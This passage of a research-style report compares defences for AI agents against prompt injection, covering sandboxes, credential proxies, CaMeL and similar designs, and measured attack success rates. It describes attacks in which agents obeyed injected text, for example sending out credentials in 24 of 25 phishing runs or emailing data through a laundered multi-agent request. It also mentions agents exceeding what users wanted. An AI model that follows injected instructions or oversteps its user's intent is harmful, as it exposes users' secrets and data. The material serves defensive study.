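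Cowork's virtual machine also keeps out the security programs that many companies use to monitor their employees' computers, so these programs can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that the standard components, including gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines, have been dependable. The failures came from parts its own engineers had built, notably the proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist. This is encouraging for mature sandboxing tools but less so for the environment view as a whole, which relies on the proxy for much of the protection.

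### The credential proxy

The web version of Claude Code runs each session in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The agent needs a token that proves the user's identity to fetch code from GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, and to send its changes back. If the token were inside the sandbox, any code there could read it.

Anthropic therefore put a second proxy between the sandbox and GitHub, as it described in 2025. Git, the program that transfers the code, runs inside the sandbox with a substitute credential that works only with this proxy. When the agent sends its changes, git includes this credential in the request. The proxy verifies the credential, then checks the request itself, for example whether the changes are going to the branch (the line of development) that the session is supposed to work on. The proxy attaches the user's real token and forwards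 the request to GitHub only if both checks pass.

One half of this design controls location and the other controls access. Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents a hijacked agent from copying it, so an attacker can't use it later from another machine. The branch check limits what the agent can do with the token during the session. Without that check, the agent could request a change to anything the token covers, and the proxy would add the token to each request. McKerchar's warning about hidden database passwords applies here too. Anthropic presents the pattern as both a security boundary and a form of least privilege.

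The proxy protects the token, rather than the cloud environment itself. Users can also set environment variables in a cloud session, and Anthropic warns against putting credentials in them because any command Claude runs can read them. One cloud session could therefore contain a GitHub token that the agent can't read and a payment key that it can. Anthropic now offers a similar proxy for Claude Code on the user's own machine. Commands get a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential on requests to hosts the user has approved.

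The credential proxy is best understood as an access control that works by moving the credential out of the agent's reach. This requires a boundary between the agent and the credential, so the environment view is right that the sandbox matters. But the boundary can be on a laptop or a server, and how much harm it prevents depends on which requests the proxy will carry out.

### What happens when people approve each action

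The usual alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code launched this way, but it led to approval fatigue, where people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, a figure that also appears in the May account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August.

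Most commands are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and they did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The August post has better evidence on whether people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users would, but a refusal rate this low still makes permission prompts a poor safeguard.

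Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits don't need approval. A developer who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight. If the number of prompts caused the decline in the study, people might also judge the remaining eight more carefully, though Anthropic hasn't reported testing this.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. It shows that a sandbox can replace most approvals. This matters because people switch off safeguards that annoy them, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts bypassed. Whether the sandbox is safer than those approvals depends on how well it limits the commands that now run without them.

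Approval fatigue is also a reason to use a measure other than a sandbox, such as having a second model review the agent's actions in place of the user. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would do this by default on individual and team plans, in a mode called "auto mode". The second model, a classifier, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* treats the classifier as a check on individual actions and not as an isolation boundary, and recommends adding such a boundary for unattended work.

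So the company that argues most explicitly for designing the environment first has made a model-based check the default for these users and left the shell sandbox optional. This doesn't refute its argument, but it does point to the effort sandboxing takes. In March, Anthropic described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. A classifier needs little setup, but it lets some dangerous actions through, including 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's March test where the agent had exceeded what the user wanted.

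### The phishing test

Evidence for the environment view comes from an attack Anthropic staged in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in what looked like a routine request from a colleague. Among ordinary setup instructions, the prompt asked Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

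Model-level defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants. They had little evidence of an attack here, because the user had supplied the attacker's instructions and obeying them looked like doing the job. Anthropic concludes that "the only defense that holds" in this situation is the environment. An egress control would have blocked the transmission, and a file boundary would have kept the credentials out of reach.

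The result is good evidence that a model can fail almost every time against a particular attack, even if its average failure rate is very low. It can't be used to estimate how often phishing works, because all 25 runs used one prompt that had already succeeded. The attack also came through the user. In an indirect injection, the user hasn't asked for the harmful action, which gives a classifier more evidence of an attack.

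Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the prompt with a sandbox in place. It infers its conclusion from how sandboxes work, and the conclusion seems correct for a strict sandbox. Claude Code's current default settings would provide less protection. Commands could still read the credentials file. In manual mode, the proxy would prompt the user to allow or deny the unfamiliar address, and the attacker has just fooled that user, so the block is certain to hold only if the user can't lift it.

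The test also doesn't settle the dispute with the access view. Anthropic says two measures would have worked, and one of them, keeping the credentials file out of reach, is a limit on access. The test is evidence against relying on the model's judgement, which supporters of the access view don't recommend either.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

All the figures so far come from Anthropic and concern its own products. NVIDIA's red team reached similar conclusions from its own attacks on agents, though it gives no success rates. Its January 2026 guidance for coding agents lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones. In the table, the workspace is the folder the agent is meant to work in, and hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt.

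| Control | Status | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved places | Mandatory | Sending data out; giving an attacker remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Planting code that other programs will run later, which can lead out of the sandbox |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Altering hooks and extensions, which often run outside the sandbox |
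| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Searching the machine for secrets and valuable files |
| Sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts | Recommended | Attacks through hooks, extensions and tools that a shell-only sandbox doesn't cover |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | Escaping by exploiting a flaw in a shared kernel |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Reusing an approval that the user gave for a legitimate purpose |
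| Supply only the secrets a task needs, preferably through a broker | Recommended | Stealing credentials that the sandbox inherited from the user's machine |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Collecting secrets, code and tools left over from earlier work |

Anthropic's experience supports the controls on configuration files. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of attacks in which Claude Code ran code from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project's folder. In the simplest case, the project included a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code loaded the file at startup. Claude Code now waits to load such files until the user has agreed. Blocking the agent from writing these files wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's file was already in the project. This is why NVIDIA also wants hooks to run inside the sandbox.

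NVIDIA's rule on approvals is harder to reconcile with the evidence on approval fatigue. NVIDIA wants a fresh decision each time, whereas Claude Code lets users approve a network host once and doesn't ask again. NVIDIA is right that an attacker can later exploit a remembered approval, but asking every time produces more prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's study got worse as the prompts accumulated. NVIDIA tries to keep prompts rare. The agent may work freely inside its workspace, except on its configuration files, and an administrator can allow specific operations in advance and forbid others so that no user can approve them. Only the remaining operations trigger a prompt. This seems a sensible compromise, though someone has to write and maintain the lists.

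By July the red team had spent six months assessing agents, many of them with chat interfaces. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict egress controls forced the testers to work through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But when credentials were present in the agent's environment, the testers could often still persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat, a legitimate channel that the network rules didn't block.

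The July post ranks its recommendations roughly by importance. The first is to restrict who can use the agent at all, followed by sandboxing, egress limits and keeping secrets out of the environment. In January, NVIDIA recommended controls on reading files outside the workspace and exposing secrets, but in July it advised never giving an agent access to lasting secrets. The difference may simply reflect the kinds of agent the team was testing. NVIDIA's testers found that keeping credentials out of the environment protected them much better than relying on a network boundary.

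### From "fully isolated" to a partial boundary

Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025 and claimed that with it "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In a May 2026 version of the product's documentation, *Sandboxing*, Anthropic still promised that the user's system "remains secure" after an injection, although the same page listed ways data could get out.

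The company's account from that same month qualifies the claim by describing an attack that sent the user's files out through an approved domain even though Cowork's sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic's current documentation is plainer, stating that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary" and warning that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

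## The view that the path from untrusted text to privileged action decides

The assistant that answers customers' emails needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and a sandbox has to let its replies out. People who hold the path view would let it keep all its privileges, wherever it runs, as long as a stranger's text can't determine how it uses them.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this view into a rule for designers. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model, so their patterns deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

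### Two models instead of one

Privilege separation is an old technique for limiting the damage from a break-in. A programmer splits a program so that the part that deals with outsiders has few powers and must go through the more powerful part for anything sensitive. Willison (2023) applied the idea to language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the harness stores the summary under a name, and the privileged model can use that name to have the summary displayed to the user without reading it.

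An injected email can't make the quarantined model send a message, even if it fools the model completely, because that model has no way to send one. But the privileged model uses values that the quarantined model supplies. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's email address, an injection can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will pass that address to the email tool without seeing it.

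Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

### CaMeL on one request

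Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email, a variation on one of Willison's examples. CaMeL's privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language:

1. Fetch Bob's latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract an email address from it.
3. Fetch the report.
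4. Send the report to the address from step 2.

The program is complete before any untrusted text arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it line by line and keeps the email in a variable that the privileged model never receives. The quarantined model must return its output in a fixed format, in this case an email address.

The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe data and don't grant access to it. Labels carry over to anything the program derives from a value, so the address, which came from an untrusted email, is untrusted too.

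Before step 4, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for sending files might allow recipients who already have permission to read the report and require the user's approval for anyone else.

If Bob's email contains an injection, the attacker can achieve very little:

| What the injected text tries to do | What happens |
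|---|---|
| Forward the rest of the mailbox | Nothing, because the program has no step that does this |
| Send a different file | Nothing, because the program fixed the choice of file before anyone read the email |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The attacker's address reaches the policy check, which stops it or refers it to the user unless the policy already trusts it |

In the last row, the policy can't distinguish a new address for Bob from an attacker's address. The user asked for the report to go to whatever address the email contains, so both carry the same labels, and the user has to decide. Approval prompts were a poor safeguard in Anthropic's study of testers. CaMeL should at least produce fewer of them than a harness that requires approval for every risky action, because it can allow a call without one when the arguments come from trusted sources.

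Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies and that approval fatigue remains a problem. Willison is nervous about any design that needs ordinary users to think about security policies, because he still finds them hard after two decades of working on application security.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, does some of the checking before any tool runs. It maps every route the program could take and checks the routes against a set of rules. If a route breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that route and can write a new program. One sample rule forbids sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. A similar rule for email would reject the plan for Bob's report without opening his email, which saves time. But the address has to come from that email, so no new program would satisfy the rule unless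 the rule made an exception for addresses the user approves.

The split between models also affects where an agent can run. Willison notes that the quarantined model's task is easier, so it could be a small model on the user's machine, while a cloud model writes the program and receives only the request. This would keep the user's data from the company that runs the cloud model. Running the quarantined model locally wouldn't make injection less likely, and a small model may be easier to manipulate, but a successful injection can only make it return a wrong value.

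### CaMeL's cost and its guarantee

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested CaMeL as a rival to their own design, running it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. The original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of roughly 35%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to their cutting the privileged model's allowed attempts from ten to three to save computation.

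CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The team first had to document the output format of every tool, because the privileged model writes a program to handle results it hasn't seen.

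CaMeL protects the plan by keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model, so the text can't affect the program that model writes. It is harder to show that CaMeL protects the data, because that depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, define a small formal language for agents and prove a noninterference theorem about it. Roughly, noninterference means that changing the untrusted inputs doesn't change what the agent visibly does, except possibly whether it finishes.

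That theorem covers their formal language, but CaMeL's actual software doesn't fully satisfy it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby, Gordon and Sands found two flaws. The interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition, and information can leak when CaMeL retries after a policy blocks a call, because the failures reveal something. The first flaw is a programming problem that better tracking could fix, but until it is fixed, a policy may be checking the wrong label.

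### FIDES and labels on the conversation

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual agent loop and doesn't need a fixed plan. It labels the whole conversation as well as individual pieces of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be public, secret, or a list of people allowed to read the data.

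When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. A summary of a trusted note and a stranger's email is untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Once a stranger's email enters the conversation, the conversation is labeled untrusted, and a policy can forbid the agent from actions such as emailing an outside address. This resembles David C's rule that the agent should drop to the sender's privileges. FIDES makes the rule more practical by hiding data in a variable whenever showing it to the model would change the conversation's label. If the model needs something from the hidden data, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore classes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern.

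On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data wasn't enough by itself. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The basic agent presumably had to obey the same policies in that comparison, because FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent with policies off.

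Costa and colleagues also prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce limits on secrets passing from one piece of data to another, but not on everything an observer could infer from which steps the agent takes.

### Letting numbers and fixed choices across

A privileged model that receives no information from untrusted text can't make decisions that depend on that text. For instance, an agent can't fix a bug without information from the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass information to the privileged one only as numbers, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. An instruction needs free text, so none of these can contain one. The designer also limits how many values can be passed at once, since a long series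 of numbers could spell out a message.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of one-hour time slots.

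In the more elaborate bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the project and returns the category of bug, the likely scale of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number and a line number. A planning model that hasn't read the report uses this to draft three repair plans. A judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan, and the privileged model then attempts the repair.

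No attack succeeded against any of the three agents. The shopping and calendar agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the bug-fixing agent fixed only 45.0% of bugs, down from 68.3%, because much of the information that helps fix a bug is in the report's wording. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to choose which values the bug-fixing agent should pass, and a designer would have to repeat it for each new kind of task.

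The protection comes from restricting types, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. But it only stops instructions, so a hostile bug report can still make the quarantined model point to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat this as misinformation rather than prompt injection. It mostly wastes effort for a bug-fixing agent, but would matter more for an agent that pays invoices, because a false amount is still a number and would pass the type restriction.

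### Letting short hints across

Twin Agent, designed by Hu and colleagues, lets free text across the boundary but keeps it very short. They reason that hijacking a strong model takes a long injection, while an agent usually needs only a little information to choose its next step. The design splits the work between an "Explore Agent", which alone can read the untrusted text, and a "Safe Agent", which alone can take privileged actions. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark. A detector blocks suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent has instructions not to trust the rest.

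On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, Twin Agent cut the attack success rate from 97.0% to zero and fixed slightly more bugs than the undefended agent. It also cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent on these tasks. On AgentDojo, it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks, but gains on the other tasks offset this loss.

Hu and colleagues then tried an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used a second model to optimise hints to persuade the Safe Agent to do something harmful, and planted text in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy out those hints. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hints every time. The attack caused the harmful action in 11 of the 232 full runs, or 4.7%.

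When the team reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so they attributed the earlier successes to chance. This isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can file more than one bug report. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. Its security depends on the detector and on the Safe Agent refusing bad hints, so it still relies partly on a model's judgement, which the path view was meant to avoid.

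### What each design gives up

These are the main results, with "before" meaning the undefended agent:

| Design | What the privileged model learns from untrusted text | Test and model | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after | Basis of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Nothing | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% | Follows from the design, with known gaps in the software |
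| FIDES | Answers in a fixed format | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | All attacks stopped with policies on | 8% more than a basic agent | Formal model of label tracking |
| Type-directed, shopping | Scores | WebShop, GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% | Follows from the design |
| Type-directed, calendar | Time slots | Simulated emails, GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% | Follows from the design |
| Type-directed, bug fixing | Categories and line numbers | SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% | Follows from the design |
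| Twin Agent | Hints of up to 100 characters | SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0.0% (4.7% under the tailored attack) | 61.2% → 62.5% | Observed only |
| Twin Agent | Hints of up to 200 characters | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% | Observed only |

Bug fixing shows the trade-off most clearly. Hu and colleagues also tested an agent whose privileged half received nothing from the bug report, and it fixed no bugs. An agent given categories and line numbers fixed 45.0%, and one given short hints fixed 62.5%. The two teams used different selections of bugs, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is plausible. Letting the privileged model learn more from the report helps it fix more bugs but weakens the guarantee.

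### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The designs that plan first work best when the user's request determines the steps. Sending the report takes the same four steps whatever Bob's email contains. Costa and colleagues contrast such tasks with requests like "complete the tasks due today" in a to-do app, where the tools needed depend on the contents of the list, which the agent has to read first. CaMeL's privileged model can write alternative branches into its program, but only for situations it predicts.

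This was the main reason CaMeL agents failed ordinary tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. An undefended agent that found it needed another step could take it. Some CaMeL agents also carried on when they should have stopped. If a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, the program might use the wrong data without detecting the mismatch, because the privileged model had written the program before the answer came back.

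Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task. An agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project may discover that it depends on a second issue, and a helpful agent would summarise both. Tool documentation also comes from outside and is meant to change what an agent does. They compare this to web browsers, which constantly load code from other sites but can usually tell where it came from and confine it. Agents cannot do either as reliably. A strict boundary between the models avoids the problem by blocking all such instructions, including the useful ones.

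### Attacks that leave the plan alone

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan may still be able to exploit it. The attacker can alter the data the plan uses, as with Bob's address, or influence which branch of the plan runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the privileged model writes a program that pays an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise schedules the payment. Whoever writes the invoice can choose which happens. This adds nothing to the plan, so CaMeL's guarantee still holds, but it violates the stricter standard of noninterference.

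The remedy for altered data is a policy, such as the rule Nikolaou and colleagues give that an agent may never send money if untrusted text influenced the recipient or the amount. This rule restricts access based on where the data came from. So under the path view, someone must still decide what the agent may do with its privileges, which is what makes least privilege hard. But that person has better information, because the labels show whether a value came from the user or from a stranger.

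Splitting the work among several agents can also reopen the path. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. They planted an injection in the database and asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, with the injected text, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then sent Julie the summary and emailed it to an outside address.

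They call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if one agent can call another and any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data affect an agent's plan. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, makes the calling agent send instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects instructions that depend on any tool's output.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. These tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they show how well it protects the plan but provide little evidence about attacks on data. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so the tests can't show a benefit for that model.

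### Has anyone adopted these designs?

In a 2026 article published by SC Media, Sophos wrote that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. It also wrote that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use. This is one vendor's assessment, and harnesses change quickly. A company could also use such a design internally without announcing it. Researchers can already experiment with these designs, since Microsoft has published code for FIDES, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have released theirs.

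The test results suggest why companies have held back. Most of the harnesses Sophos names are coding tools, and strict separation hampers coding most because the agent has to keep reading results and changing its approach. Twin Agent avoids most of that problem but can't offer a guarantee. For other kinds of agent, a company would have to document its tools, write policies and accept that some tasks will fail.

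Sophos calls the designs promising but advises companies not to wait for them. It recommends assuming that an attacker will take control of the model, and limiting the damage with measures outside the model, such as isolated credentials, egress controls and human approval.

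## Does location or access change how often an injection succeeds?

Sophos advises companies to assume that an attacker will take control of the model, but how often this happens still matters. That depends on how often an attacker's text reaches the model and how likely the model is to follow it, which are the first two factors of exposure.

### How an attacker's text reaches the model

In the two cases from Brave described earlier, the injections reached the models by different routes. Tabstack, the cloud service, read hidden instructions on a web page it was summarising, and its reasoning log shows that it treated them as part of the task. Cotypist, the Mac autocomplete program, read an injection in a document on the user's computer.

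The injection routes differed because the products read different things. An autocomplete program with a cloud model would have read the same document, and a browsing agent with a local model would have read the same page. This fits Brave's conclusion that the risk exists wherever the model runs. Brave competes with Mozilla in browsers, but both developers confirmed the problems, and Mozilla had a fix within three weeks.

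The location of an agent's tools matters more. Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a tool installed on its own machine and keep the tool at one version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it after the company has approved it. But reviewing a tool's code doesn't check the content the tool fetches. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still fetch a project description file that contains an injection.

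If a single injection gets into the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, the agent reads it again every time it starts. An agent that starts once each working day would read it about 250 times a year.

Access most directly affects how many injections reach the agent, because an attacker can try to write to anything the agent can read. Anthropic gives two reasons why browser agents are risky: any page, advertisement or embedded document might contain an injection, and the agent can take many different actions once hijacked. The first increases the number of injections that reach the agent and the second increases the harm a successful one can do, but neither makes the model more likely to obey a given injection.

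### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of how attackers use injections on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, which takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages, for phrases common in injections. They used Google's Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

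In many of the real injections, site owners were playing pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone, or trying to add context to AI summaries, get assistants to recommend their business over its competitors, or keep AI agents off the site. Google also found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and some that told the agent to delete the user's files. These were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google didn't find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

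The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages the category contained, so nobody can use the figure to estimate how often a browsing agent would encounter such a page. The search may also have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The study is even less useful for judging the risk to a mail assistant, because an attacker can email their target directly.

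Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to cut their own costs.

### Twenty flaws and where the model ran

PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, makes the most direct argument that a local model offers no protection. Its *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* lists 20 flaws, dated from December 2023 to August 2026, that the company found in products from Microsoft, Google, Slack, Zoom and others. PromptArmor says none of them stemmed from where the model was hosted.

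One of the flaws was in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Its chat window displayed the model's output as a live web page, so manipulated output could make the window send data to an outside server. The fix is to stop the window from doing this, and it would be the same for a cloud model.

Ten of the 20 entries name a weakness in the controls that let a person approve or reject the agent's actions, and nine name insecure display of the model's output (one entry names both). Three entries involve a sandbox. Its network controls failed in the Zoom entry and one of the two Anthropic entries, and in the Snowflake entry the agent had a tool that could run code outside it. The list therefore supports the claim that where the model computes doesn't matter, but not the broader claim that location is irrelevant, because the boundary around the agent's code mattered in those three cases.

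PromptArmor chose the cases and sells a service that looks for such flaws. The list also can't show whether local models are easier to fool, because it contains only successful attacks, and calculating a success rate would require counting the failed ones too. PromptArmor describes only one of the products, Ollama, as built to run models locally. The evidence is mostly about what the surrounding software does after the model has followed the attacker's text.

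### Current attack success rates

The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, came from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic has since retired it because the company's models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on pre-release tests, uses a newer benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and other developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition and that tended to work on more than one model.

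| Model | Developer | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

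Anthropic ran these tests and its own models came first, so the ranking deserves some caution. The set-up doesn't obviously favour them, though, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

A more independent result supports the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic was one of the sponsors, but the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

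Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. At 3.1% per attempt, 15 independent attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed at least once 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. Successes are evidently concentrated in certain situations. An attacker who finds one can do much better than average, while repeated attempts elsewhere may never succeed.

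### Why adaptive attacks matter

A static test uses a fixed set of attack texts. A defence can do well on it because its developers have seen those texts or similar ones. A real attacker can change the wording after a failure and try again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. In one of the team's automated methods, a language model proposed attack texts, a program scored them by how the defended system responded, and the model then varied the most promising ones. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

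Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. One of them, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four separate detectors that scan text for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the other failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

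These attackers worked under unusually good conditions. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they could see its confidence score for whether each text was an injection. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The 95% figure is therefore no better than the 1% figure as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the adaptive result does show that a low attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence of security.

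Anthropic's results show that a low injection success rate can quickly become outdated. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. The July system card gives a success rate of 7.03% for the later Opus 4.8 in coding. Either the newer model was weaker or the test had become harder, but the earlier result was a poor guide to the later one in both cases.

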